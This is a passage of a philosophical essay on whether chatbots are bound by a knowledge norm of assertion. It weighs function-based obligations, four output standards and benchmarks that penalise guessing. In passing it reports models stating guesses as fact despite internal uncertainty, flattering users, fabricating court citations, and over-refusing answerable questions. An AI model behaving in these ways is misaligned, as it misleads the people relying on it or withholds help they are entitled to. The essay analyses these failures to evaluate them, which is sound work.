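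GPT-5-mini's readiness to decline questions is more encouraging. But Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 confidently stated some answers it was unsure about, which suggests that a model can have some indication that an answer is unreliable and still present it as fact.

To test whether a model is responding to its own ignorance, researchers could compare its refusals with how consistent its answers are. Counting how often it says "I don't know" can't show this. Suppose researchers ask a model when each of 100 bridges opened, repeating each question 20 times. It nearly always gives the same year for 50 of the bridges, but its answers vary widely for the other 50. They then tell it to answer only if it knows. If it declines 45 of the inconsistent questions and 5 of the consistent ones, something in it is probably tracking the difference. If it declines 25 of each, it has learned to decline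 half the time regardless of how consistent its answers are.

Settled answers aren't always knowledge. A model that learned 1931 from a misprinted guidebook may repeat it every time, so the test measures something closer to confidence. But a human speaker can't check any more directly whether she knows something, and few people would say this frees her from the norm.

Researchers could also alter the activity inside the model that seems to track its uncertainty, as Marks and Tegmark did for the truth of statements. If the model's refusals changed accordingly, this would be good evidence that it declines because it is uncertain. Researchers could also make guessing attractive, for example by telling the model that the user would be delighted if it supplied a date. A model that still declined would be giving more weight to its lack of grounds than to the chance to please.

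### What would make the standard a duty?

A model that passed such tests would do much more than a thermometer does, but a device could respond to its own uncertainty without following any norm, much as a smoke alarm beeps when its battery is low. To follow the knowledge norm, a model would also have to connect its uncertainty with what the norm requires, withholding the date because it doesn't know it and the user is relying on what it states. It should still give the same date when the user asks for a guess or a line of fiction, and it should apply the norm to kinds of statement that its training never covered. These abilities come in degrees, so a model might be an agent with respect to some questions and not others.

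A model with all these abilities might still have no interests. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, it then couldn't be sanctioned, so the norm wouldn't apply to it. Requiring that a speaker be open to sanction may be asking too much. A dying woman who tells her nephew where the deeds to the house are shouldn't present a guess as fact, even though she will be dead before he can check and nobody will be able to penalise her. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that she belongs to a community whose members have been able to hold her to account all her life, whereas no chatbot has ever been accountable in that way.

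That reply explains how people come to have the duty, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to have it. If a model could understand and follow a requirement not to guess, telling it that it ought not to guess would serve much the same purpose as telling a person. Its lack of interests would matter more to the question of what anyone could do to it if it guessed anyway.

Even then, the duty would cover only the guesses that the model can recognise. If an internal state of the chatbot marked 1931 as a guess and the chatbot stated the date anyway, it arguably broke a duty, provided that it could also have acted on the norm.

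## Do artefacts have obligations because of their functions?

Simion and Kelp (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that an AI system has obligations because it has functions, much as a heart does. On their view, a chatbot can have obligations even if it cannot recognise its guesses and withhold them, which a duty not to guess has so far seemed to require.

Simion and Kelp start by asking what makes an AI system trustworthy. Philosophers usually hold that a trustworthy person is more than reliable. Annette Baier thought that a trustworthy person must also act from goodwill, and Nancy Potter that they must have a certain virtue. But people ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer doesn't seem to depend on whether the car has goodwill. Simion and Kelp propose instead that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations. A babysitter's obligations,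 for example, include watching the children and feeding them. To extend this account to cars and chatbots, Simion and Kelp have to show that these have obligations too.

### Design and history

A thing's design function is what its maker intended it to do. A thing can have a design function without ever fulfilling it, as many failed inventions show. An etiological function, like the heart's, comes from a history of success. Artefacts often have both. Cutting is a knife's design function because its designer meant it to cut, and its etiological function because earlier knives cut usefully enough that people kept making them.

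Each kind of function has its own norm for working properly. A knife works properly by the design norm if it works as its designer intended. It works properly by the etiological norm if it works in a way that leads to cutting reliably enough in normal conditions. A knife that meets one norm usually meets the other. But suppose a designer wrongly thinks that a wavy plastic blade will slice bread. The blade moves through the loaf as planned but tears it to pieces, so the knife works properly only by the design norm.

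Simion and Kelp think that the etiological norm overrides the design norm in such cases, because what matters most about a thing with a function is that it reliably fulfils its function. They add that later designs tend to adopt any more reliable way of working that people discover. This is probably true, but it doesn't establish which norm should take precedence before the design changes.

Sometimes we seem to judge a thing by its design rather than by the usual function of its kind. A toddler's plastic knife is designed to cut badly, and nobody considers it defective. Simion and Kelp could answer that it belongs to a different type, which exists because earlier knives of that type didn't hurt toddlers. That is plausible, but then whether a thing is defective depends on which type we assign it to, and it is hard to decide which type a chatbot belongs to.

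### The system that missed simple tumours

Suppose two clinics each have an AI system for diagnosing cancer. One system recognises ordinary tumours, but a design flaw leaves the other unable to recognise even the simplest ones. Both work exactly as designed, so if obligations came only from design, the two would be equally trustworthy. Worse, if a system's design included a line that made it crash whenever it encountered an ordinary tumour, it would be supposed to crash.

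Simion and Kelp use this case against a view they adapt from Katherine Hawley, who holds that trustworthy people avoid commitments they won't fulfil. We might treat an AI system's design plan as its commitments. We could explain what is wrong with the flawed system if being a cancer diagnostic system brought further commitments, as entering a profession does for people. But only particular products have design plans, not general kinds of product, so it isn't clear where the further commitments would come from.

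The etiological norm gives a simpler explanation. Cancer diagnostic systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so a system that can't recognise them is malfunctioning, even if it works exactly as its designer planned.

The same approach explains why we demand different things of different systems. A credit-scoring system plausibly ought to explain its verdicts, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why so that they can improve their credit score. A diagnostic system may not have to, because patients would often understand little of the explanation.

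Deriving an artefact's obligations from its etiological function doesn't work for the first artefact of its kind. The first diagnostic system had no predecessors and so no etiological function. If its design had made it unable to detect simple tumours, it would have violated no obligation under this approach, but it would have been just as dangerous to patients as a later system with the same flaw.

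### The engineered navigator

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, accepts that AI systems have functions but doubts that functions create obligations. Imagine that a bioengineer creates a human being who is set on navigating vehicles her whole life, and that she survives because she is good at it. Navigating is both what her designer intended her to do and the reason she still exists. Yet she wouldn't violate any obligation if she took up gardening instead. The AI in a satellite navigation device seems to be in the same position, since its makers programmed it to navigate and it continues to exist because it does.

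Choi also considers two ways someone might derive an obligation from the device's function. If the device has the goal of navigating well, failing to pursue that goal would be irrational, but this would make navigating well rational for the device, not obligatory. Alternatively, the device might have to protect its own existence, as one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics requires, and be able to do so only by navigating well. This argument must explain why the device has to protect its existence. If the explanation is that the device must benefit people because its makers programmed it to, the argument assumes that design creates obligations, which is what it was supposed to show.

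A third possible argument comes from virtue ethics. On some versions, people ought to exercise their core capacities because doing so is part of living well, and a device might similarly live well by navigating. But Simion and Kelp can't easily use this argument, because they want an account that works even if AI systems can't have virtues.

Replying to their critics in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) deny that things have an obligation to fulfil their functions whatever the circumstances. A navigation device that nobody installs in a car doesn't breach an obligation by guiding nobody, because it isn't in normal conditions. Nor does a device in a car that nobody drives, because it isn't functioning at all. They write that "what ought to be the case" is that such things fulfil their function when functioning normally in normal conditions.

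### Obligations or standards?

This reply limits the obligation but doesn't show that there is one. Even if Choi's navigator is awake, healthy and sitting beside a driver who needs directions, she doesn't seem obliged to give them.

The phrase "what ought to be the case" also suggests a standard, since it has the form of Sellars's ought-to-be, which applies to clocks as well as people. A system that was unable to recognise tumours would usually have no duty to recognise them, but that inability is what breaches the obligation Simion and Kelp have in mind. They also ascribe the same kind of norm to hearts, which nobody could reasonably blame. Their argument for a prescriptive norm of assertion relied on human agents who dislike criticism, and neither hearts nor diagnostic systems are such agents. So their "obligations" seem to be evaluative norms.

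Simion and Kelp could answer that some obligations don't require any psychology. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, criticises other parts of their account but defends this one. Many human obligations depend on features that AI systems lack, such as the ability to make agreements. But Carter holds that function-based obligations are of a different kind, and that we can reject them only by denying either that AI systems have functions or that functions generate norms. There seems to be a third option, which is to accept that functions generate norms but hold that these norms are standards rather than obligations.

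One could also make the account consistent by saying that the navigator has an obligation to navigate, in the same thin sense in which a heart has an obligation to pump. But she could ignore that obligation all her life without being at fault or needing an excuse, so it isn't a duty.

Kelp and Simion also want to keep some link between values and norms, such as the principle that we ought to promote value. If a working diagnostic system is valuable, somebody ought to make sure that it works. The designer or the clinic would have that duty, as a clockmaker may have one when a clock strikes badly, but the system would not.

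Their best answer is probably that they don't need duties. They want to explain how patients can rationally trust a machine that has no goodwill, and a standard is enough for that. A patient needs to know that the system works as such systems should, not that it would be at fault if it didn't. We can therefore accept most of the account and treat "obligation" as a technical term. But then we can't conclude that a chatbot that fails to meet one of these obligations has done something wrong in the sense that matters for blame.

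### Can a machine betray us?

*Network of AI and trustworthy* (Song 2023) defends the view that trustworthiness requires goodwill. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance by saying that only trust can be betrayed. Song argues that, if they are right, an account on which AI systems can be trustworthy implies that they can betray us, which is hard to believe.

Kelp and Simion doubt that their account implies that artefacts have obligations, but they don't find the conclusion absurd. In an example they borrow from Hawley, John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will bring them tomorrow and may be disappointed if he doesn't, but they aren't entitled to feel betrayed, because no norm requires him to bring them. Betrayal seems to involve a normative expectation, which rests on a norm and not just on past experience. AI systems are subject to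 norms that come from their functions, so people can have normative expectations of them. Kelp and Simion conclude that, if normative expectations are what distinguish trust from reliance, AI systems can betray us.

By the same reasoning, a failing heart would betray its owner, but people who say their bodies have betrayed them don't usually mean that an organ has wronged them. The mistake may be to assume that an expectation about a thing is always a claim against it. Someone who buys a kettle is entitled to expect it to boil water, and not merely because other kettles do. If it doesn't, her complaint is against the shop or the manufacturer. The visitor who got 1931 from the chatbot may also have been entitled to a better answer, but this doesn't show that the chatbot owed him one.

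Kelp and Simion's stronger reply is that trust may not require the possibility of betrayal. People say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one, and Song's argument implies that they are confused. Religious believers also trust a God whom they consider incapable of betraying them. If trust doesn't require this possibility, machines can be trustworthy even if they can't betray anyone.

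Song suggests looking at the whole network around an AI system, including its designers, companies and legal institutions. Song counts the network as trustworthy if the technology is reliable and the people involved are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well. Their objection seems right, but Song's view makes better sense of betrayal, because a network includes people who can owe others something. *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn 2026) has since reworked the network account with a form of utility analysis.

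### A recommender that works perfectly

YouTube's recommender system chooses videos that will keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. Carter reports research findings that this is partly why it recommends more conspiracy videos than people's searches would suggest. If the system's obligations come from its function, and it keeps people watching as well as any system could, then it meets all its obligations and should be maximally trustworthy, but most of us would call it untrustworthy.

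The account could avoid this result by counting only functions of representing things accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces. Carter thinks this would exclude too much. The function of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system, is to write useful programs, not to describe the world. It would not count as trustworthy, for the same reason as the recommender, even if its programs always worked.

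Kelp and Simion prefer to count all functions. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because preventing them isn't one of its functions. Similarly, someone who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. They agree that there are moral norms about whether people should use or modify the recommender, but think these norms don't affect how trustworthy it is.

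This is consistent, and close to what Geach said about good burglars. But it also shows that a thing can fulfil its function perfectly and still be bad for the people who rely on it, since keeping people watching serves YouTube whether or not it benefits the viewer.

Rune Nyrup, who raised the same objection, proposes a different source of obligations. According to Kelp and Simion, Nyrup derives them from the norms that should govern the social practices an AI system takes part in. These are roughly the norms that would best allow a practice to achieve its overall purpose. A chatbot that answers visitors' questions in place of a guide would take on some of the guide's obligations, though these might differ somewhat because the system can change the practice. For example, a diagnostic system might have to explain its verdicts only if doctors came to depend on it so much that they could no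 longer explain the verdicts to patients.

Kelp and Simion doubt that this helps with the recommender, which may perfectly serve the practice of recommending things to watch. Nyrup suggests that a social practice might have to benefit everyone or help people hold one another accountable. But then recommending videos to keep people watching may not be a social practice, in which case the recommender wouldn't get any obligations from it. Moral norms could still give the recommender obligations if they applied to anything that plays a human role in a practice, but it seems implausible that they apply to the machines that have replaced people in many factories.

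Nyrup's proposal is more helpful than theirs for working out what people need from a system, but it has the same difficulty, because an artefact can take over a person's function without taking on that person's duties. Suppose a farmer puts up a scarecrow to replace a boy who used to chase birds off the field. If the birds ignore the scarecrow, it is a bad scarecrow, but it doesn't have the boy's duty to stay awake.

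### What is the function of a chatbot's answer?

We can still use function-based norms to grade the chatbot's answers about the bridge. The grades depend on what the function is.

| Function | A guess of 1931 | A lucky guess of 1934 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To continue the text plausibly | Success | Success | Success |
| To please the visitor | Success if he likes it | Success if he likes it | Probably a failure |
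| To inform the visitor | Failure | Right date, but a malfunction | No date, but no malfunction if the chatbot has no grounds for one |

The last row follows from the etiological view that working properly depends on how a thing works, not just on its result on one occasion. A chatbot that normally gets its dates from excellent sources may pass on a misprint without malfunctioning. But presenting guesses as facts isn't a reliable way to inform people, so a chatbot that does this malfunctions whether or not the guess is correct. Presenting a guess as a fact also violates the knowledge norm in either case.

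*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that hallucination is a structural result of the transformer architecture behind these models. Hallucination could still be a malfunction, like a tumour detector missing simple tumours.

Deciding which row applies is harder. Carter wrote in 2023 that although people often use ChatGPT to find facts, its training favoured conversational fluency over accuracy when the two conflicted. But developers have since trained models for correctness as well. Moreover, a system's etiological function depends on the benefits that keep such systems in existence, so it may not be what the developer trained the system to do.

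One of those benefits is surely information. TechFreedom's advocacy paper *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) cites a figure that 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, use AI to find information. Many of them would presumably stop if the answers were usually false.

Chatbots may also stay in use because they please people. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots from mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study reportedly also found that this flattery made users less willing to repair conflicts. Even if flattery doesn't really benefit users, pleasing them could still be a function of chatbots. Kelp and Simion can't easily insist that functions must be good for users, because they accept that a recommender can have the function of keeping people watching.

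For a plain factual question, pleasing people and informing them may not be so different. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) describes a chatbot's task as producing text that meets the desire the user has described. A visitor who asks when the bridge opened has described a desire for the date, not for an answer he will like. If the chatbot answers 1931, he may be pleased, but only because he thinks he has been given the date.

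The intentions of ChatGPT's designers also support the view that its function is to inform. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the designers built it to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions. It compares ChatGPT to a thermostat, which has no intentions of its own but displays the temperature because its makers designed it to. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) considers where in training a model could acquire a function that involves the world. Such a function is hard to find in pretraining, but later feedback from people on whether answers are true can give the model some history of selection for truth. However, people who don't know when the bridge opened can only reward a date that sounds right.

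### Who settles the function of a general-purpose model?

A model that answers questions, writes stories and corrects spelling probably has no single function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system's functions depend on what people design, deploy or use it to do, regardless of what its training selected for. A chatbot that a museum puts on its website to answer factual questions has that function. These "deployment functions" also avoid the problem of the first diagnostic system, because it would have the function of recognising tumours as soon as a clinic used it for that.

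The parts of a system can have deployment functions too, even if nobody knows what they do. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that resisted seawater, so on this account the minerals had the function of forming the structures. Similarly, suppose a part of the museum's chatbot helps it answer well by registering which dates are guesses. If that part doesn't register 1931 as a guess, it malfunctions, even though no engineer deliberately put it there.

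But it seems better to say that a use gives a thing a function only if the deployer invites that use, or if it is so common that it helps explain why the service continues. If any use by anybody were enough, someone could check dates with a model that a company offers only for writing fiction, and its invented dates would be malfunctions. That would be like calling a butter knife defective because it makes a poor screwdriver. The user's request can narrow the function further. If a novelist asks the museum's chatbot to make up an opening date for an imaginary bridge, 1931 is a good answer.

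The deployer's private intentions shouldn't determine what counts as a good answer either. Suppose the museum's managers only wanted to keep people on the website longer, and the chatbot does this very well. If the website invites visitors to ask about local history, a made-up date for the real bridge is still a bad answer.

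## What would a knowledge standard for model outputs require?

The knowledge norm can serve as a standard for a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot has no duties. But Williamson worded it for speakers who know things, and it isn't obvious what an answer needs in order to meet it when a machine produced the words. There are at least four possibilities:

- On the knower standard, the system itself must know what it states.
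- On the hearer standard, the output must be fit to give knowledge to the person who reads it, which is roughly Kelp and Simion's evaluative norm.
- On the gauge standard, the output must come from a reliable indicator, as a reading from a good fuel gauge does.
- On the truth standard, the output only has to be true.

A guess of 1931 fails all four. The lucky guess of 1934 and a date the chatbot has properly looked up are more useful for comparing them.

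### Can a chatbot know when a bridge opened?

The knower standard is closest to Williamson's wording, but it depends on whether language models can know anything. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that models don't even form beliefs. It describes a model's answer as a random walk through a network of words, where each step depends on probabilities learned from human writing. On this account, nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones, and making the model larger doesn't change this. The paper holds that a model's answers fit the facts only when the probabilities happen to match them or when something external, such as a database, constrains the output.

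"Happen to" seems too strong. A model answers that Paris is the capital of France because its training text contains that claim many times, and people wrote the claim because it is true. If the capital were Lyon, the text and the answer would both be different. The chatbot's lucky answer of 1934 has no such connection to the bridge. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity that track whether statements are true, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that true and false continuations look the same from within the model.

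None of this proves that models have knowledge. The number of rings in a tree trunk also depends on the facts, but a tree doesn't know its age. If models can't know anything, "Paris is the capital of France" fails the knower standard along with "1931". Even "I don't know" fails, because the chatbot wouldn't know that this was true of itself. Every answer would get the same grade, so a museum couldn't use the standard to choose between two chatbots.

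Pupils can learn about evolution from the creationist teacher, who doesn't know that humans evolved, so people who want information may not need a source that knows. It is therefore reasonable to look for a standard that can be applied without settling what goes on in the model.

### Right twice a day

The truth standard is easy to apply, since anyone who has the old newspaper notice can check a date against it. Its weakness is that the answer "1934" meets the standard even if the model got the date right by luck.

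The stopped café clock is a version of an example Bertrand Russell gave in 1948. The woman who reads it gets the right time but doesn't know it, since the clock would have shown 4:35 whenever she looked. Similarly, the chatbot would have been just as likely to answer 1934 if the bridge had opened in 1936.

Counting correct readings is a poor way to compare clocks, as Lewis Carroll illustrated with a joke. He asked whether it is better to have a clock that is right once in two years or one that is right twice a day. People naturally choose the second, which is a stopped clock. The first loses a minute a day, so it is right only once every 720 days, but it is obviously the better clock because its owner can correct for the error.

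A plaque dated by a lucky guess of 1934 is just as accurate as one based on research. But the person ordering the plaque has to decide whether to trust the chatbot before finding out whether its answer is right. Knowing what sort of source the answer came from helps with that decision, whereas knowing that true answers are good and false ones bad does not.

### Fuel gauges and archers

In "Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial" (2006), Ernest Sosa compares learning from what people tell us with learning from instruments. A driver can learn from a fuel gauge that the tank is half full, even though the gauge itself has no knowledge. Roughly, Sosa thinks an instrument can give us knowledge of some matter only if, given how it is built and where it is placed, it would not easily give a false reading about matters of that kind.

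Both of the chatbot's guesses fail this test because the process that produced them gives false dates very easily. "I don't know" is a good output if the chatbot declines because it has no grounds for a date, much as a warning light comes on when a gauge's sensor has failed. If the chatbot declines one question in three, whatever the question, the output is more like the flicker of a faulty light.

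Reliability isn't enough to make an output good, since even a good gauge sometimes gives a false reading. Requiring truth as well isn't quite enough either. A chatbot that copied 1934 from the guidebook whose two errors cancelled out would give a true answer from a normally reliable source, but only by luck.

Sosa deals with this elsewhere by comparing beliefs to an archer's shots. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back, the shot may hit the target, but not because of the archer's skill. The best version of the gauge standard is therefore that an output should be true *because* it came from a reliable source.

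### Three kiosks

Even an answer that meets the gauge standard may not give its reader knowledge. Suppose the museum lobby has three identical kiosks. One runs a chatbot that looks dates up in the archive, and the other two run chatbots that make dates up. A visitor happens to use the one that checks the archive and gets 1934. The answer meets the standard, but many philosophers would deny that he now knows the date, since he could easily have used another kiosk and would have believed its answer just as readily. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made this problem famous with the example of a driver who sees the one real barn in a district full of barn façades.

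A single chatbot can be like all three kiosks at once. It may be highly reliable on capital cities and little better than chance on small bridges, yet it answers both kinds of question in the same tone. Unlike most kitchen thermometers, chatbots aren't labeled with the range in which they are reliable, so users may not notice when they have gone beyond it.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, come close to the hearer standard by asking when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. They draw on Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must be right and must also show some sign by which other people can tell this. They set three conditions, on top of ordinary accuracy:

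- The system must make the limits of its competence clear when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. A general disclaimer isn't enough.
- The user must be able to inspect and challenge the basis of the output.
- The system must not disregard what its users and the people affected already know.

Karnatak and colleagues ask only whether the outputs of AI systems work as though they had the relevant qualities, without assuming that the systems know or believe anything. A system can be accurate and still fail the first condition, for instance by sounding certain about a correct date that it had little basis for.

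This seems too demanding as a standard for knowledge. A tourist can come to know where the station is by asking a stranger, without checking any evidence, and a chatbot that dismissed a visitor's memories of a bridge might still tell him when the bridge opened. But Karnatak and colleagues are mainly concerned with work such as medicine and law, where being able to check an answer matters more.

The table applies the four standards to the bridge. Its last column covers a chatbot that finds the newspaper notice and reports the date correctly.

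| Standard | Guess of 1931 | Lucky guess of 1934 | "I don't know" | 1934 from the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knower | Fails | Fails | Passes only if the chatbot can know that it doesn't know | Passes only if chatbots can know things |
| Hearer | Fails | Fails | Gives no date, but can tell the visitor to look elsewhere | Passes if the visitor can tell it from a guess |
| Gauge | Fails | Fails | Passes if the chatbot declines for lack of grounds | Passes |
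| Truth | Fails | Passes | True of the chatbot, but gives no date | Passes |

Users ultimately care about the hearer standard. The gauge standard is easier to test, because researchers can measure a system's reliability without studying everyone who reads its answers. But it does not cover whether users can recognise a reliable answer, so a chatbot that meets it may still need to show where its dates come from.

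### One answer or a thousand

We can say whether a single answer is true, but reliability is a property of a system that we can assess only over many answers. A system with a good record can therefore still give a bad answer, and its record depends on which answers we count.

Suppose a chatbot answers 900 questions about famous dates and gets 891 right, then answers 100 about obscure dates and gets 10 right. Overall it is right about 90% of the time, but someone who asks it about the bridge, whose date is obscure, should expect a success rate nearer to 10%. Any answer belongs to many groups, such as answers about dates, about bridges, or about events that only one newspaper recorded, and the success rate differs from group to group. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing the right group the generality problem, and they have no agreed solution. For the bridge, though, a group made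 up mostly of famous dates would plainly be misleading.

Some tests now evaluate the system by repeating or varying the question. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right *every* time. A rival company's model got the best score, 92.4%. This measure is stricter than ordinary accuracy, since a model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each run would get it right ten times in a row only about 90% of the time.

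The AA-Symmetry test from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, asks 120 questions in several equivalent forms, for example with the options reordered or a yes/no question negated. It measures how consistent the model's probabilities are across these forms. If they are inconsistent, something other than the facts is affecting the answer, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

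### Taking away the reward for guessing

The usual tests of language models apply something like the truth standard, because they reward a lucky guess but not "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank that answer below one containing a made-up fact. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly criticizes four older tests, and adds that they can't distinguish a model that declines appropriately from one that fails.

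Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to write a confidence threshold, *t*, into the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it does better to decline. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so the model should answer. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points, and a threshold of 0 removes it, which restores the usual scoring.

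Penalising wrong answers is an old idea in education. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule in which a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with every score multiplied by 1 − *t*, so the same answers are worth giving under both.

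The penalty works on a model's answers as a group. Suppose the chatbot has a 20% chance of being right about each of 100 obscure bridges. If it guesses every time, it can expect to gain 20 points for 20 correct answers and lose 240 for 80 wrong ones, at 3 points each. Its total would be −220, compared with 0 if it had declined to answer. But each of the 20 lucky answers still earns a full point. The test therefore applies the truth standard to each answer, but holds the system as a whole to something much closer to the gauge standard.

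*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a penalty also can't make a model's confidence accurate. If a model's confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 60%, it will answer and lose 0.6 points on average. Even a model with perfectly accurate confidence could clear the threshold without knowing the answer, just as the friend in the lottery example didn't know that the ticket had lost, despite the long odds against it.

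### Should the model be told?

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly. If it isn't, no single way of answering is best, because a bold model does better when the penalty for mistakes is light and a cautious one does better when it is heavy. They compare hiding the penalty to giving students an exam without telling them how much a mistake will lower their score, which the students might reasonably complain about.

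*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), by contrast, tests products that search a collection of documents before answering, but doesn't tell them the scoring rule. Wrong answers lose 4 points, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. The researchers withheld the rule to measure how readily the products decline to answer in ordinary use, not how well they follow instructions about scoring.

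Both approaches make sense, because they test different things. A stated threshold is an instruction, and the results show how well a model can adjust to it. A hidden threshold is only a standard for judging the outputs. Hiding it would be unfair to a student, who could have acted on it, but checking a fuel gauge without warning isn't unfair to the gauge. The hidden penalty is also closer to how visitors use the museum's website, since they don't state a threshold when they ask about the bridge.

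### What current models do

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one of the main tests that penalise errors. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one of these questions, which asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The test's overall score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

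When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of the score.

The test also has a "hallucination rate", which measures how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it declined. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and the other one wrongly would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%.

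The current version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer without web search or other tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public and corrected ambiguous ones, so the new results aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the hallucination rate at the highest effort setting was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra, so knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model decline the questions it can't answer.

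Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seems to behave very differently. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that its hallucination rate was the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Suppose two models each get 45 out of 100 questions right. A test that counted only correct answers would rank them equal. But if one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other 4.2%, then, ignoring partly correct answers, the first gives about 32 false answers and declines 23 questions, while the second gives about 2 false answers and declines 53. More than two in five of the first model's answers would be false, compared with about one in twenty of the second's.

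Anthropic uses a similar measure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of what the company published about its Claude Mythos Preview, defines its net score as correct answers minus incorrect ones, again without web search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that this model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, so the number of wrong answers must have risen by more than the number of right ones.

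However, declining more often isn't always an improvement. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested small open models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined everything it should have, but also 36% of the questions it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. Qwen3.5-9B did better than either, declining 92% of the questions it should have and only about 6% of those it should have answered.

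How much a false answer should count against a model is partly a choice. In its overall ranking, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test twice as much weight as avoiding hallucinations. A developer that trains its models to do well on a particular score also makes such a choice, and may be open to criticism for it. The results are also weak evidence about a chatbot that can search the museum's archive, since it might find the notice and have no need to guess. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, the usual scoring still rewards guessing whenever a search finds nothing.

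### No certificate, no statement

Jülich's *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (March 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a system should make a flat assertion only if it has an inspectable certificate of entitlement. This is roughly something that other people can examine to see what entitles the system to make the assertion.

For the bridge, a reference to the newspaper notice might serve as the certificate. The lucky answer "1934" would then fail even though it is true, because the chatbot could not provide a certificate for it. Unlike a scoring penalty, this rule excludes individual lucky answers. "I don't know" would still be acceptable, since it makes no claim about the date. A clear guess such as "possibly 1931" would presumably be acceptable too. A model's confidence of 95% wouldn't obviously count as a certificate, because a visitor can't examine what the figure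 is based on.

A certificate doesn't guarantee knowledge either. A chatbot could give the date as 1931 and cite the misprinted guidebook, and anyone who checked the page would find that date. The rule is therefore closer to the justified belief norm than to the knowledge norm, but it also requires the grounds to be visible.

In that respect it is stricter than the standard we apply to people. Most of us know that Paris is the capital of France but cannot produce evidence for it or remember where we learned it. If a chatbot had to attach a certificate to every such remark, its answers would become tedious, and it would have to withhold many things that are true and well supported by its training text. These drawbacks are easier to accept for a machine that can attach a reference in a second and whose reliability on any given question is hard for users to judge.

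A more serious worry is that a model can also fabricate the certificate. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. So the certificate has to come from something other than the model's own text, such as a search tool that stores the document it found, and somebody has to be able to open that document. Karnatak and colleagues similarly insist that a citation is enough only if users can tell whether the source supports the specific claim.

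How strict the standard is can also depend on what people will do with the answer. A visitor who is curious about the bridge may be happy with "probably 1934", but anyone about to have the date engraved should ask to see the newspaper notice.

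## Does it make sense to blame the system?

Suppose the woman who ordered the plaque didn't ask to see the newspaper notice. After the engraver has finished, a neighbour tells her that the bridge opened in 1934. She goes back to the museum's website and types, "You told me 1931. How could you?" The chatbot replies that it is deeply sorry. Many people have scolded a chatbot like this, but doing so may make no more sense than shouting at the stopped café clock.

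### Resentment and management

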